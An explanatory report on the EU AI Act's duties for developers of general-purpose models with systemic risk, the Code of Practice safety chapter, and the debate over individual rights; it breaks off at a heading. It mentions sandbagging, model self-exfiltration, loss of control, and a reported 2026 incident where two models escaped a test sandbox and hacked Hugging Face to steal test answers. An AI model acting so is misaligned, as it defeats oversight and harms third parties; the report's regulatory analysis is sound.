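The software firm might also train the model further on its own collection of CVs. Under the guidelines, the firm would become the provider of a new model only if this extra training used more than a third of the original compute. For the planned model, that threshold would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations, far more than adapting a model to recruitment would normally take.

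The experts who drafted the safety rules described below were already worried about the 10^25 threshold in July 2025. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they said they had written the rules for about five to 15 companies. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years, though most would no longer be among the most advanced. They suggested raising the threshold, adding measures of capability, or giving developers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the Omnibus left both that requirement and the figure unchanged.

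A threshold based on training compute can also miss a dangerous model, because better methods let developers build more capable models with less compute. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, begin with the number of parameters, the training data and the compute. The Commission adds that for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A small model that can work alone for hours with other software might qualify on that basis.

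### Notifying the Commission and contesting the label

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The developer can calculate the model's compute from the training plan, so the deadline may well pass before training has finished. If the Commission learns of a model that the developer hasn't reported, it can designate the model as posing systemic risk.

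The developer may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission accepts that a developer can base this argument on the model's lack of high-impact capabilities. This could help a company whose training run went badly, or one that used 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train a model that only matches the leading models of two years earlier.

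A developer that contests the label must still meet the duties while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the developer's argument, the duties end when it informs the developer of its decision. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a developer that did nothing while waiting could have been in breach for months.

After the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the developer must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment, and the request must give reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must also ensure that an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk is published, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

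### The four duties in Article 55

Once the planned model has the label, the EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires its developer to:

- evaluate the model with standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they come from developing, selling or using the model;
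- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and where appropriate to national authorities "without undue delay";
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Article 55 states these duties briefly and does not specify which risks the developer must examine, how much risk is too much, or how many days amount to undue delay. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies most of this detail. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for developers of all general-purpose models, while its Safety and Security chapter is only for those whose models have systemic risk.

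Independent experts drafted the Code in consultation with developers, civil society and others, and several researchers known for their work on AI safety took part. The safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), has ten commitments, each divided into more specific measures. The Code is voluntary, so "must" below refers to what a developer has to do after signing it. The developer of the planned model is assumed to have signed.

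### Choosing which risks to examine

The developer first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will assess and limit systemic risks and who is responsible. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It then sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. After release, the developer reviews the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate or that its staff are not following it.

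The second commitment concerns identifying risks. Every signatory must examine four of them, which the chapter calls "specified systemic risks":

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" who want such weapons;
- loss of control, in other words "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model";
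- cyber offence, which means "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems";
- harmful manipulation, defined as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through attempts to influence large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

Developers follow a more open procedure for all other risks. The developer first lists possible systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on a set of examples that includes risks to non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes and the environment. It then considers the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic.

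Suppose the developer notices that its model tends to mark down CVs with career breaks. "Discriminatory bias" is among the sources of risk it must consider, and a flaw in the model could spread to every hiring tool built on it. But a systemic risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities, and much weaker models discriminate too. The developer could conclude in good faith that the bias, however serious, does not meet the definition. One could argue in response that the harm is worse at the frontier because employers hand more of the decision to more capable models. The developer makes this judgment itself, although it must later describe to the AI Office how it identified its risks. It has no such choice about biological weapons, and rights groups object to the difference.

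For each risk it identifies, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. In a biological scenario, someone with basic laboratory training might use the model to solve practical problems they could not otherwise solve.

### Testing the model

The third commitment requires the developer to analyze each risk. The developer collects information that does not depend on the model, from sources such as research literature, incident databases and expert interviews. It also evaluates the model, works out how each scenario could unfold, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It may give the estimate as a numerical range or as a word such as "moderate", which is harder for an outsider to check or compare.

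Samwald and colleagues set more exact requirements for the evaluations. Tests must be at least state of the art and must include open-ended exploration, since a fixed set of questions could miss an ability nobody expected. Testers must also try to bring out everything the model can do, which is called elicitation. They might give the model more computing time, connect it to other software or train it further, and they must do this at least as skillfully as the people likely to misuse it would. They also have to minimize the risk of sandbagging, where a model performs worse on a test than it could.

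In the biological scenario, the public version of the model might refuse to discuss pathogens. This would show that the safeguards worked on those questions, but not what the model could contribute if someone bypassed them. The testers should therefore have access, where appropriate, to a version with as few safeguards as possible and to the model's written reasoning. They also need enough time. Under the chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

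With two exceptions, the developer must have outside evaluators test the model, as well as testing it with its own staff. These evaluators must be independent of the developer in their finances, operations and management.

The developer may skip outside evaluation for a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on that risk. To qualify, the developer must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur, the model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks apart from negligible or minor differences, and there must be no other reason to think the risk has materially increased. The reference model must itself have completed the full assessment or have been on the market before the chapter's publication, and the developer must know enough about how the reference model works. The exemption suits a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. A new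 model that advances the frontier should rarely qualify, at least for risks that grow with capability.

The developer may also go ahead without outside evaluators if it cannot find qualified ones. It must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is more worrying because it could apply to the most capable models. Few people have the expertise to test for biological or nuclear risks, and a developer in a hurry has little reason to search for longer than required. Without the exception, however, a shortage of evaluators could keep a safe model off the market.

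The developer must keep monitoring the model after release. It must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards and the model's written reasoning, if available, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

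### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The fourth commitment requires the developer to decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it has written itself. Under Measure 4.1, signatories "describe and justify" in their frameworks how they will make this decision. The chapter sets no maximum probability of catastrophe and no common list of capabilities that would rule out release.

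For each of the four specified risks, the developer must define its criteria as tiers based on what models can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. For other risks, the developer may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must justify why its criteria keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. It must also include a safety margin in case its tests have missed something, the model's capabilities improve or the safeguards fail.

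For biological risk, the developer of the planned model might define three tiers. In the lowest, the model offers little beyond a textbook. In the middle tier, it helps a novice complete steps that normally require an expert, and in the highest, it helps experts make something more dangerous than they could alone. If the tests place the model in the middle tier, the framework might allow release only with filters on the model's answers and checks on certain customers. Another company with the same results might define its tiers differently and release its model with fewer precautions.

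In the framework, the developer also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. This gives the AI Office some warning, though how much depends on how well the developer forecasts.

If the risks are not acceptable, the developer may not proceed. It has to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes this as a cycle that developers must repeat until every identified risk is acceptable. The commitment covers development and use as well as sale, so a developer that finds unacceptable risks during training should not carry on with a plan to fix them before launch.

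Letting each company set its own risk limits has a weakness, since the company profits when its model meets them. But regulators have no agreed figure for how much a model may raise the chance of a biological attack, and a figure chosen in 2025 might have been badly wrong. Requiring companies to write down and justify their criteria at least makes it harder for them to change the limits unnoticed after seeing test results. This requirement works best if someone at the AI Office can recognize a poor justification.

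### Safeguards and security

The fifth commitment covers safety measures and lets the developer choose among them. A developer might filter dangerous material out of the training data, monitor what users ask, train the model to refuse certain requests, or release it first to a small group of vetted customers. The chosen measures must be sufficiently robust against deliberate attempts to defeat them, such as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

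The sixth commitment is meant to prevent theft of the model, since a thief could remove its safeguards and use it freely. The developer must set a security goal that specifies which attackers it intends to withstand. These must include outside groups with roughly the abilities of ten experienced professionals, several months to work and a budget of up to €1 million. They must also include insiders, which the chapter defines to cover both dishonest employees and an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. The chapter does not expressly list foreign intelligence services, but a developer would have to include them if it expected them to attack.

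Samwald and colleagues are much more specific about securing the model's parameters than about acceptable risk. For example, the developer keeps a register of every place where it stores the parameters, encrypts them, screens staff who could reach them and runs the model in isolated environments. The developer may instead use other measures that achieve the same objectives.

A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. For the same reason, the commitment ends for a model when its developer publishes its parameters, but only if the developer has first decided that the risks of publishing them are acceptable.

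### What the AI Office and the public receive

The seventh commitment requires the developer to write a Safety and Security Model Report before releasing the planned model. In it, the developer must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and name foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see some of the evidence themselves. It must also include any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality. If there were none, the developer must explain which exception applied.

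The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market. It may accept a delay of up to 15 business days if it believes the developer is acting in good faith and it receives an interim report with the main justification. This is not a licensing system, because the developer does not have to wait for a reply before releasing the model. People may therefore already be using the model if officials find a serious flaw in the report's reasoning.

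The developer must update the report when something materially undermines the report's justification, such as a serious incident, a new tool that makes the model more capable, or a better testing method. It must also provide an update at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, with exceptions for cases such as models that are unchanged or about to be replaced.

The eighth commitment covers responsibility for systemic risk within the company. A developer can meet the main requirement by giving a board committee oversight of systemic risk and making the executives who run research or products responsible for managing it. An executive who isn't responsible for those activities monitors their work, and internal auditors or a similar body check the whole arrangement. The developer must also promote a culture in which staff can challenge decisions about risk. One sign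 of such a culture is that the company doesn't punish employees who report systemic risks to the authorities.

Under the tenth commitment, the developer keeps detailed records on the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after release and provides them to the AI Office on request. It publishes summaries of the framework and the model report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it may remove sensitive commercial information. The rejected job applicant might be able to read a summary, but she has no right to see the full report, which probably contains nothing about her CV.

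### Reporting serious incidents

Article 55 requires developers to report "without undue delay", and the ninth commitment sets deadlines for the first report. Each deadline depends on the type of harm the model directly or indirectly led to.

| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape from secure storage | 5 days |
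| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline runs from the day the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and exceptional circumstances can extend it. The developer reports the incident if it suspects a connection is reasonably likely, even without proof. Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. The developer sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolution.

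The last row of the table could cover the hiring tool. If the model caused the tool to discriminate illegally, the developer might have to report a breach of fundamental rights within 15 days, even if it had earlier decided that bias was not a systemic risk. But the developer would first have to learn what had happened, perhaps without help from the applicant or the employer. It must tell other firms, users and third parties about any direct channels for reporting incidents, and must also look for incidents in sources such as news reports and research papers. Discrimination spread over thousands of separate hiring decisions would still be much harder to notice than a power cut.

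### The Code's legal weight

A developer that follows all ten commitments has good evidence, but no guarantee, that it complies with Article 55. The introduction to the safety chapter states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". In a recital to the Omnibus, the European Union describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and confirms that they give no presumption of conformity.

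A harmonised standard covering the duties in Article 55 would give that presumption, and under the article, the Code is a stopgap until one appears. The standards now in preparation are for high-risk systems such as the hiring tool. As of October 2026, the Commission had apparently not requested one for the model duties, so the Code may remain the stopgap for years.

Signing still has practical advantages. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. On its page for *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other methods of compliance would. The Commission also said that during an initial period, which ended in August 2026, the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every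 commitment as acting in good faith and would not reproach them for violating the Act.

The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give the Code more legal force. Under the original Article 56(6) of the EU AI Act (2024), the AI Office and the AI Board assessed whether a code was adequate. The Commission could then approve it through an implementing act, a binding legal measure, and "give it a general validity within the Union". Under the new version, the Commission makes the assessment itself, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result.

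The European Union justifies the change as simplification, because a code with so little legal effect does not strictly need formal approval. The original text did not specify what general validity would mean for a company that had not signed the Code. General validity might have made the Code the benchmark for every developer, but the Commission can no longer use Article 56(6) to attempt this.

The amendment left some drafting errors. Article 55 still refers to developers that do not follow an "approved" code, although the amendment removed the procedure for approving one. Under the Omnibus recital, developers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The recital cites Articles 53(4) and 54(2) for this, but Article 54(2) concerns authorized representatives. The intended reference is probably Article 55(2), which lets developers of models with systemic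 risk rely on codes. A court would be unlikely to stop developers from relying on the Code because of these errors.

### Who has signed

In April 2026, the Commission listed 28 companies and other organizations that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small firms that probably have no model with systemic risk, so the Safety and Security chapter has little relevance to them. At the end of July, days before enforcement began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code.

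xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It must therefore show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list either.

Refusing to sign the Code does not exempt a company from Article 55. If Meta sells a model with systemic risk in the EU, it must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model, just as OpenAI must. It must also demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Meta could design a process that suits it better, but the Commission would find it harder to compare Meta's evidence with that of companies using the Code's format.

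The drafters recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. In April 2026 the Commission was still offering the July 2025 text. Some requirements can become stricter without a revision, because the chapter repeatedly demands the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. A test that was good enough in 2025 may therefore not be enough for the planned model. Adding discrimination or any other risk to the list of four specified risks, however, would require changing the Code itself.

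## The case for individual rights

Europe's digital-rights and consumer groups wanted the AI Act to include a right to an explanation. In November 2021, seven months after the Commission proposed the law without one, more than 100 organizations asked for it in a joint statement. They included Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), which represents more than 40 national consumer bodies, also campaigned for it. In 2025, rights groups also pushed for the Code of Practice to make developers treat discrimination as seriously as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

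### Why people are owed reasons

A bank that refuses someone a loan can find out why, but the borrower usually can't. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) presents the right to an explanation as a way to correct this imbalance of information and power. Without an explanation, a borrower cannot tell whether the bank used the wrong data, discriminated against her or made a defensible decision she dislikes.

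BEUC therefore judges an explanation by what the person can do with it. It cites *Ligue des droits humains*, a case about police data, in which the Court of Justice held that people should be able to decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether to go to court. BEUC applies the same standard to Article 86, arguing that the company should disclose the purpose of the AI system, the data it used and how they led to the result. In BEUC's view, the explanation should also help the person recognize breaches of the Act itself, such as ineffective human oversight or biased data.

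This goes further than the wording of Article 86, which mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An employer could easily tell a rejected applicant that no recruiter opened her CV, and she would then learn something about the tool's human oversight. But the employer may not know whether the tool's training data were biased. BEUC wants official guidelines to settle how much companies must disclose, and new legislation if the guidelines prove insufficient.

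On this view, the institution that made the decision must give reasons for it, however good its software is. If a bank told the borrower that its model predicts defaults better than any loan officer, it would not have explained why it turned her down. If the bank cannot justify the refusal, it should not have left the decision to the model. BEUC also expects companies to be more reluctant to use criteria that they may later have to defend. This deterrent is weaker if a company can invent a respectable reason after the fact.

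The argument rests on harms that are already occurring, so it does not depend on forecasts. A developer that follows the Code has to estimate when its models will reach new levels of danger, but a rejected applicant can point to a decision that has already been made. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, stress that AI's effects on human rights are "already happening today". They mention models that reproduce racist stereotypes, generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or make false and defamatory claims about real people.

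### What complaints can reveal

People affected by a system may run into problems that its testers did not think to look for. Amnesty International documented a severe case in 2021. The Dutch tax authority had used a risk-scoring system to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims, and the system treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. Officials reviewed the high-risk claims by hand, but nobody told them why the system had selected those claims. The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. A test of whether the software worked as designed would have found nothing wrong, because the nationality factor was part of the design. Parents, their lawyers and journalists did much to expose the problem.

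BEUC wants to make this kind of discovery part of normal enforcement. A person would first request an explanation under Article 86 and, if the explanation suggested a breach, complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. These complaints would be better founded than ones based only on suspicion.

The authority has no duty to act on a complaint, which weakens the right to complain. A single complaint also rarely reveals a pattern. The applicant who took two years off to care for a parent sees only her own score. To show that the tool penalizes career breaks, someone would have to collect and compare many applicants' scores.

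### The Uber and Ola rulings

Drivers for Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, did this under the GDPR. They were backed by the App Drivers and Couriers Union and Worker Info Exchange, an organization that helps workers obtain the data companies hold on them. Most of the drivers worked in Britain, but they sued in Amsterdam because the companies' Dutch subsidiaries were responsible for the drivers' data.

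Several Uber drivers lost their accounts, and therefore their work, after the company's systems flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. It found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, treated the decisions as solely automated and ordered Uber to explain them. In two related rulings on the same day, the court required Uber to explain how it allocated rides and set fares, and Ola to explain how it scored drivers for fraud risk and earnings.

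The companies argued that the information was a trade secret and that the drivers were abusing their rights by coordinating their requests. The court rejected both arguments for most of the disputed data. Its decision on coordination mattered well beyond these drivers, because pooling the answers to such requests is how workers can discover that a system treats some of them worse than others.

Uber had to show what its employees had contributed to each decision, and it could not. The drivers did not have to understand the fraud-detection software or prove it inaccurate. Rights groups hope for something close to this from Article 86, which would also apply where the employees' contribution was real.

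But the cases took almost three years. In October 2023 a Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply fully with the ruling on the deactivated accounts. A driver without the support of a union or an expert organization would probably have given up long before then.

### How many people use these rights

Most people do not exercise their data rights. In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey, a year after the GDPR took effect, about two-thirds of respondents had heard of the right to access their data, but fewer than one in five said they had used it. About four in ten knew that they could have a say when decisions about them are automated, and fewer than one in ten said they had done so. Even the last figure may be too high, since some respondents could have been thinking of an ordinary customer service complaint.

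Companies do not have to publish how many people ask them to explain automated decisions, so nobody knows how many such requests they receive across the EU or how often the answer is useful. Figures on enforcement are better but not encouraging. The Austrian privacy group noyb calculated that only about 1.3% of cases before EU data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. (An authority can also order a company to answer a request without fining it, so the share of people who got something out of complaining is probably higher.)

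A critic could conclude that the right to an explanation will mostly help people with time, confidence and legal knowledge, who are not the people most at risk. To rely less on individual initiative, BEUC wants deployers to explain any automated decision that has significant effects, without waiting for a request. Under its proposal, a company that thinks it owes no explanation would have to say why within a short, fixed period.

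Organizations can also act for many people at once. The directive on representative actions allows consumer bodies to sue on behalf of groups of consumers. BEUC argued in 2022 that the directive should cover the AI Act, and the final Act made that change. Under the GDPR, non-profit groups can represent individuals in complaints and court cases.

These are good answers, but the law only partly supports them. Article 86 gives people a right to obtain an explanation, and guidelines could encourage companies to offer one without being asked but could hardly require it. Representative actions protect consumers, which helps bank customers more than jobseekers. For a rejected job applicant, the realistic model is still the Uber case, with a union or specialized group willing to pay for years of litigation.

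### How discrimination left the mandatory list

Rights groups generally support duties on developers. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organization, welcomed outside assessments of models and the requirement that developers define an unacceptable level of risk. It objected that these safeguards would not apply to most risks to fundamental rights.

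The first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, according to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*. Meyer (2025), in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, traces how the treatment of discrimination and disinformation changed over the next two drafts.

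| Version | Discrimination | Disinformation and elections |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Systemic risk | Large-scale disinformation is a systemic risk |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Systemic risk | Large-scale manipulation, such as election interference, is a systemic risk |
| Third draft, March 2025 | For "potential consideration" | Harmful manipulation is mandatory; other risks to democracy are for "potential consideration" |
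| Final Code, July 2025 | Developers must consider it and decide whether it is systemic | Harmful manipulation is mandatory; developers must consider other risks to democracy |

On 25 March 2025, Brando Benifei, who had led negotiations on the Act for the European Parliament, and other current and former negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, to protest against the third draft of the code of practice. *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025) quotes their complaint that assessing various risks to rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary". They called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to use a code of practice to narrow a law that legislators had already agreed on.

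"Entirely voluntary" was an understandable exaggeration. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald et al., 2025) required signatories to select any other foreseeable systemic risk if it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But the drafters' summary of changes referred to additional risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". A developer who wanted to leave out discrimination could have found a reason in either passage.

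Marietje Schaake, a former member of Parliament and one of the drafters, responded within two days. According to Meyer, she praised the letter's treatment of the law's scope and promised to work with all sides on the final text. The Commission said only that it would wait for the final draft before taking a position.

Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the talks on the EU's AI Code of Practice on 2 April. According to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations*, it cited the lack of safeguards for the right to information and the "tech industry’s overwhelming influence". Its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said that the draft contained no concrete provision against the dangers AI poses to reliable information.

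Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, also blamed industry. They concluded that large technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages from early on", according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*. Benifei suspected American pressure too, and told Meyer that no concession would ever be enough for the Trump administration.

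The drafters described a more open process. They said the AI Office had chosen them for their expertise and independence, and that they had received 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. They held workshops with developers too, where critics suspected the real influence lay. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues also mention a workshop for civil society, so developers were not the only ones who could speak to the drafters directly. None of this shows who persuaded whom, but discrimination moved off the mandatory list while industry was lobbying for a lighter Code.

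### Did the law allow the change?

The drafters had a legal reason for the shorter list. The Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, and weaker models discriminate too. CDT replied that this adds a second requirement, because a model must already be advanced to fall under the rules, and each risk must then result from the capabilities that make it advanced. CDT would instead consider the scale of a model's impact, since a widely used model can spread an ordinary fault to thousands of products.

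*Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter whose signatories included the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19, made a similar argument. The signatories relied on the Act's preamble, which mentions harmful bias and discrimination as possible systemic risks, and on the negotiators' account of their intent.

The wording alone supports the drafters' position. Neither the preamble nor the negotiators' later recollections can remove that link from the definition. But the definition also mentions fundamental rights, so it would be odd if a developer could assume that no risk to those rights counts as systemic.

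In its best argument, CDT accepts the drafters' test and claims that some discrimination meets it. It cites research on how language models treat African American English, a dialect spoken mainly by Black Americans. Larger models processed the dialect better but could also show more prejudice against its speakers. If that holds for frontier models, the growth in scale that makes them capable also makes some bias worse. One line of research on one dialect cannot show that discrimination in general works this way, but it is enough reason to make a developer check.

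The letter's signatories also rejected the drafters' practical argument that compliance should be easy for companies that already had safety frameworks. According to the signatories, only one of the frameworks the drafters cited made a serious attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. A Code that followed existing practice would therefore have the same gaps.

### Whether other laws fill the gap

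The drafters said they took the omitted risks seriously but had found them "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named the rules for AI systems, the GDPR and two laws on large digital companies (the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act). CDT examined each of these.

The Act's strictest rules for systems apply only to high-risk uses, so a general chatbot built on a biased model may not be subject to them. Even the provider of a high-risk tool has to manage only risks it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by giving users technical information. CDT concludes that bias from the underlying model would fall outside this duty.

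That seems too pessimistic for the hiring tool. The software firm could test its rankings for bias, change how it uses the model's output or buy a different model. It would have little help, however, because the third draft required developers to document their measures for detecting bias in the data but not to share that documentation with firms that built on their models. The software firm would be responsible for fixing a problem that the developer knew most about.

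The other laws leave larger gaps. The Digital Services Act requires only online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to fundamental rights. The Digital Markets Act regulates companies the Commission has designated as gatekeepers and does not require them to assess these risks. The GDPR applies when a developer processes personal data, but CDT notes that authorities decide case by case whether it covers the model itself. The GDPR also offers little protection against a model that spreads false information about an election.

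The delay to the high-risk rules further weakened the drafters' answer, because some of the protections they had pointed to will not apply to hiring, credit or education until December 2027. In November 2025, more than 120 civil society organizations and trade unions, including EDRi, had opposed the Commission's plans to loosen digital rules, calling them the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. Two months later, BEUC published its case for a stronger Article 86 while legislators were considering a change that would leave the article with almost nothing to apply to.

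### What the groups won in the final Code

The drafters restored part of what the rights groups had lost. As ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes, signatories to the final Code must consider fundamental rights as one of the types of risk, although developers still decide whether a particular risk is systemic. This fits the Act's definition better than the third draft did, since it keeps the link to advanced capabilities without deciding in advance whether a risk is systemic.

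*The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by the human-rights group WITNESS, calls the final Code "a significant step" toward including fundamental rights but criticizes a "closed-doors process conducted with industry". It asks the Commission to involve civil society and academics in future updates.

In the preamble to the final chapter, Samwald and colleagues recognize the importance of involving civil society and ordinary people in understanding a model's effects. But this statement of principle gives a rejected jobseeker no way to make a developer listen to her.

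### Present harm and future catastrophe

The argument about lists reflects a worry that concern about catastrophe crowds out attention to people whom AI is already harming. Companies and regulators have limited staff, and a team preparing tests for biological weapons is not checking how AI scores job applicants' CVs. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues contrast current abuses with "theoretical or long-term existential risks", though they blame the third draft more on corporate pressure than on people who worry about catastrophe.

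Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, agreed about the priorities. In *EU AI Act* (2025), it called loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than a plausible hazard, though it accepted cyberattacks as a concrete danger. It wanted the Code to concentrate on more immediate concerns and argued that small developers could not prove they had dealt with risks on which there was no scientific consensus. Models have become far more capable and independent since that comment in March 2025, so its dismissal of loss of control is much harder to defend now.

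Samwald and colleagues respond to the point about missing consensus with the precautionary principle. Signatories should consider current trends in AI development when identifying risks if the data are too poor for a complete assessment. If a developer waits for the science on loss of control to be settled, the findings might come too late to be useful.

There is little evidence that one concern displaces the other. The drafters gave legal reasons for dropping discrimination from the mandatory list while keeping loss of control, and removing loss of control would not have changed those reasons. None of the official reasons for postponing the high-risk rules concerned catastrophic risk. The Future Society and Pour Demain, which both work on large-scale risks from advanced AI, also supported the joint letter. They evidently saw no conflict in asking developers to examine discrimination as well.

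## The case for duties on developers

In July 2026, sixteen months after Hugging Face played down loss of control, it became the victim of an apparent case. Two OpenAI models escaped from a secure test environment, exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face's live systems. According to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, they were trying to cheat on a test by stealing the hidden answers.

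Nobody could have asked for an explanation under Article 86, because no employer or bank had made a decision about anyone. AI-safety researchers, who study how to stop advanced AI from causing large-scale harm, want the law to impose duties on developers before such incidents happen. "We got lucky this time," said Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management.

### Who wrote the safety chapter

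People from this field helped write the rules. Nine independent experts, in three working groups, led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, introduces them in his talk *The EU Code of Practice*. Matthias Samwald, a professor in Austria who works on testing AI models, led one group with Marta Ziosi, an AI governance researcher, and Alexander Zacherl, an early member of Britain's AI Security Institute. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, led another with Daniel Privitera, who works on AI risk in Germany, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, a co-founder of the same institute. Marietje Schaake's group included Markus Anderljung of GovAI, an AI governance research center, and Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford.

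So several of the nine had worked on catastrophic risk before they joined. Rights groups might see this as one reason why the drafters kept weapons and loss of control on the mandatory list but removed discrimination. That experience does not show whether the drafters' legal argument for the shorter list was right.

### Near silence on Articles 86 and 14

AI-safety organizations have written very little about the right to an explanation or about human oversight of high-risk systems. A long statement by the chairs and vice-chairs on what the EU's rules still needed, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's site, mentions neither. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI discusses only the duties on model developers in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), as does CSET in its assessment of the Code. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce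 large-scale risks, covers the rights side of the Act in its newsletter. For instance, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports on a draft template for the fundamental rights assessments that Article 27 requires, but offers no opinion on it.

This is probably a division of labor, not hostility. The drafters had a mandate to write rules for models, and they state in their preamble that the chapter does not concern AI systems. The Future Society and Pour Demain also backed the rights groups' letter on discrimination. Still, readers have to reconstruct the safety community's case against relying on individual rights from what its members write about risk in general.

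### Why individual rights might not be enough

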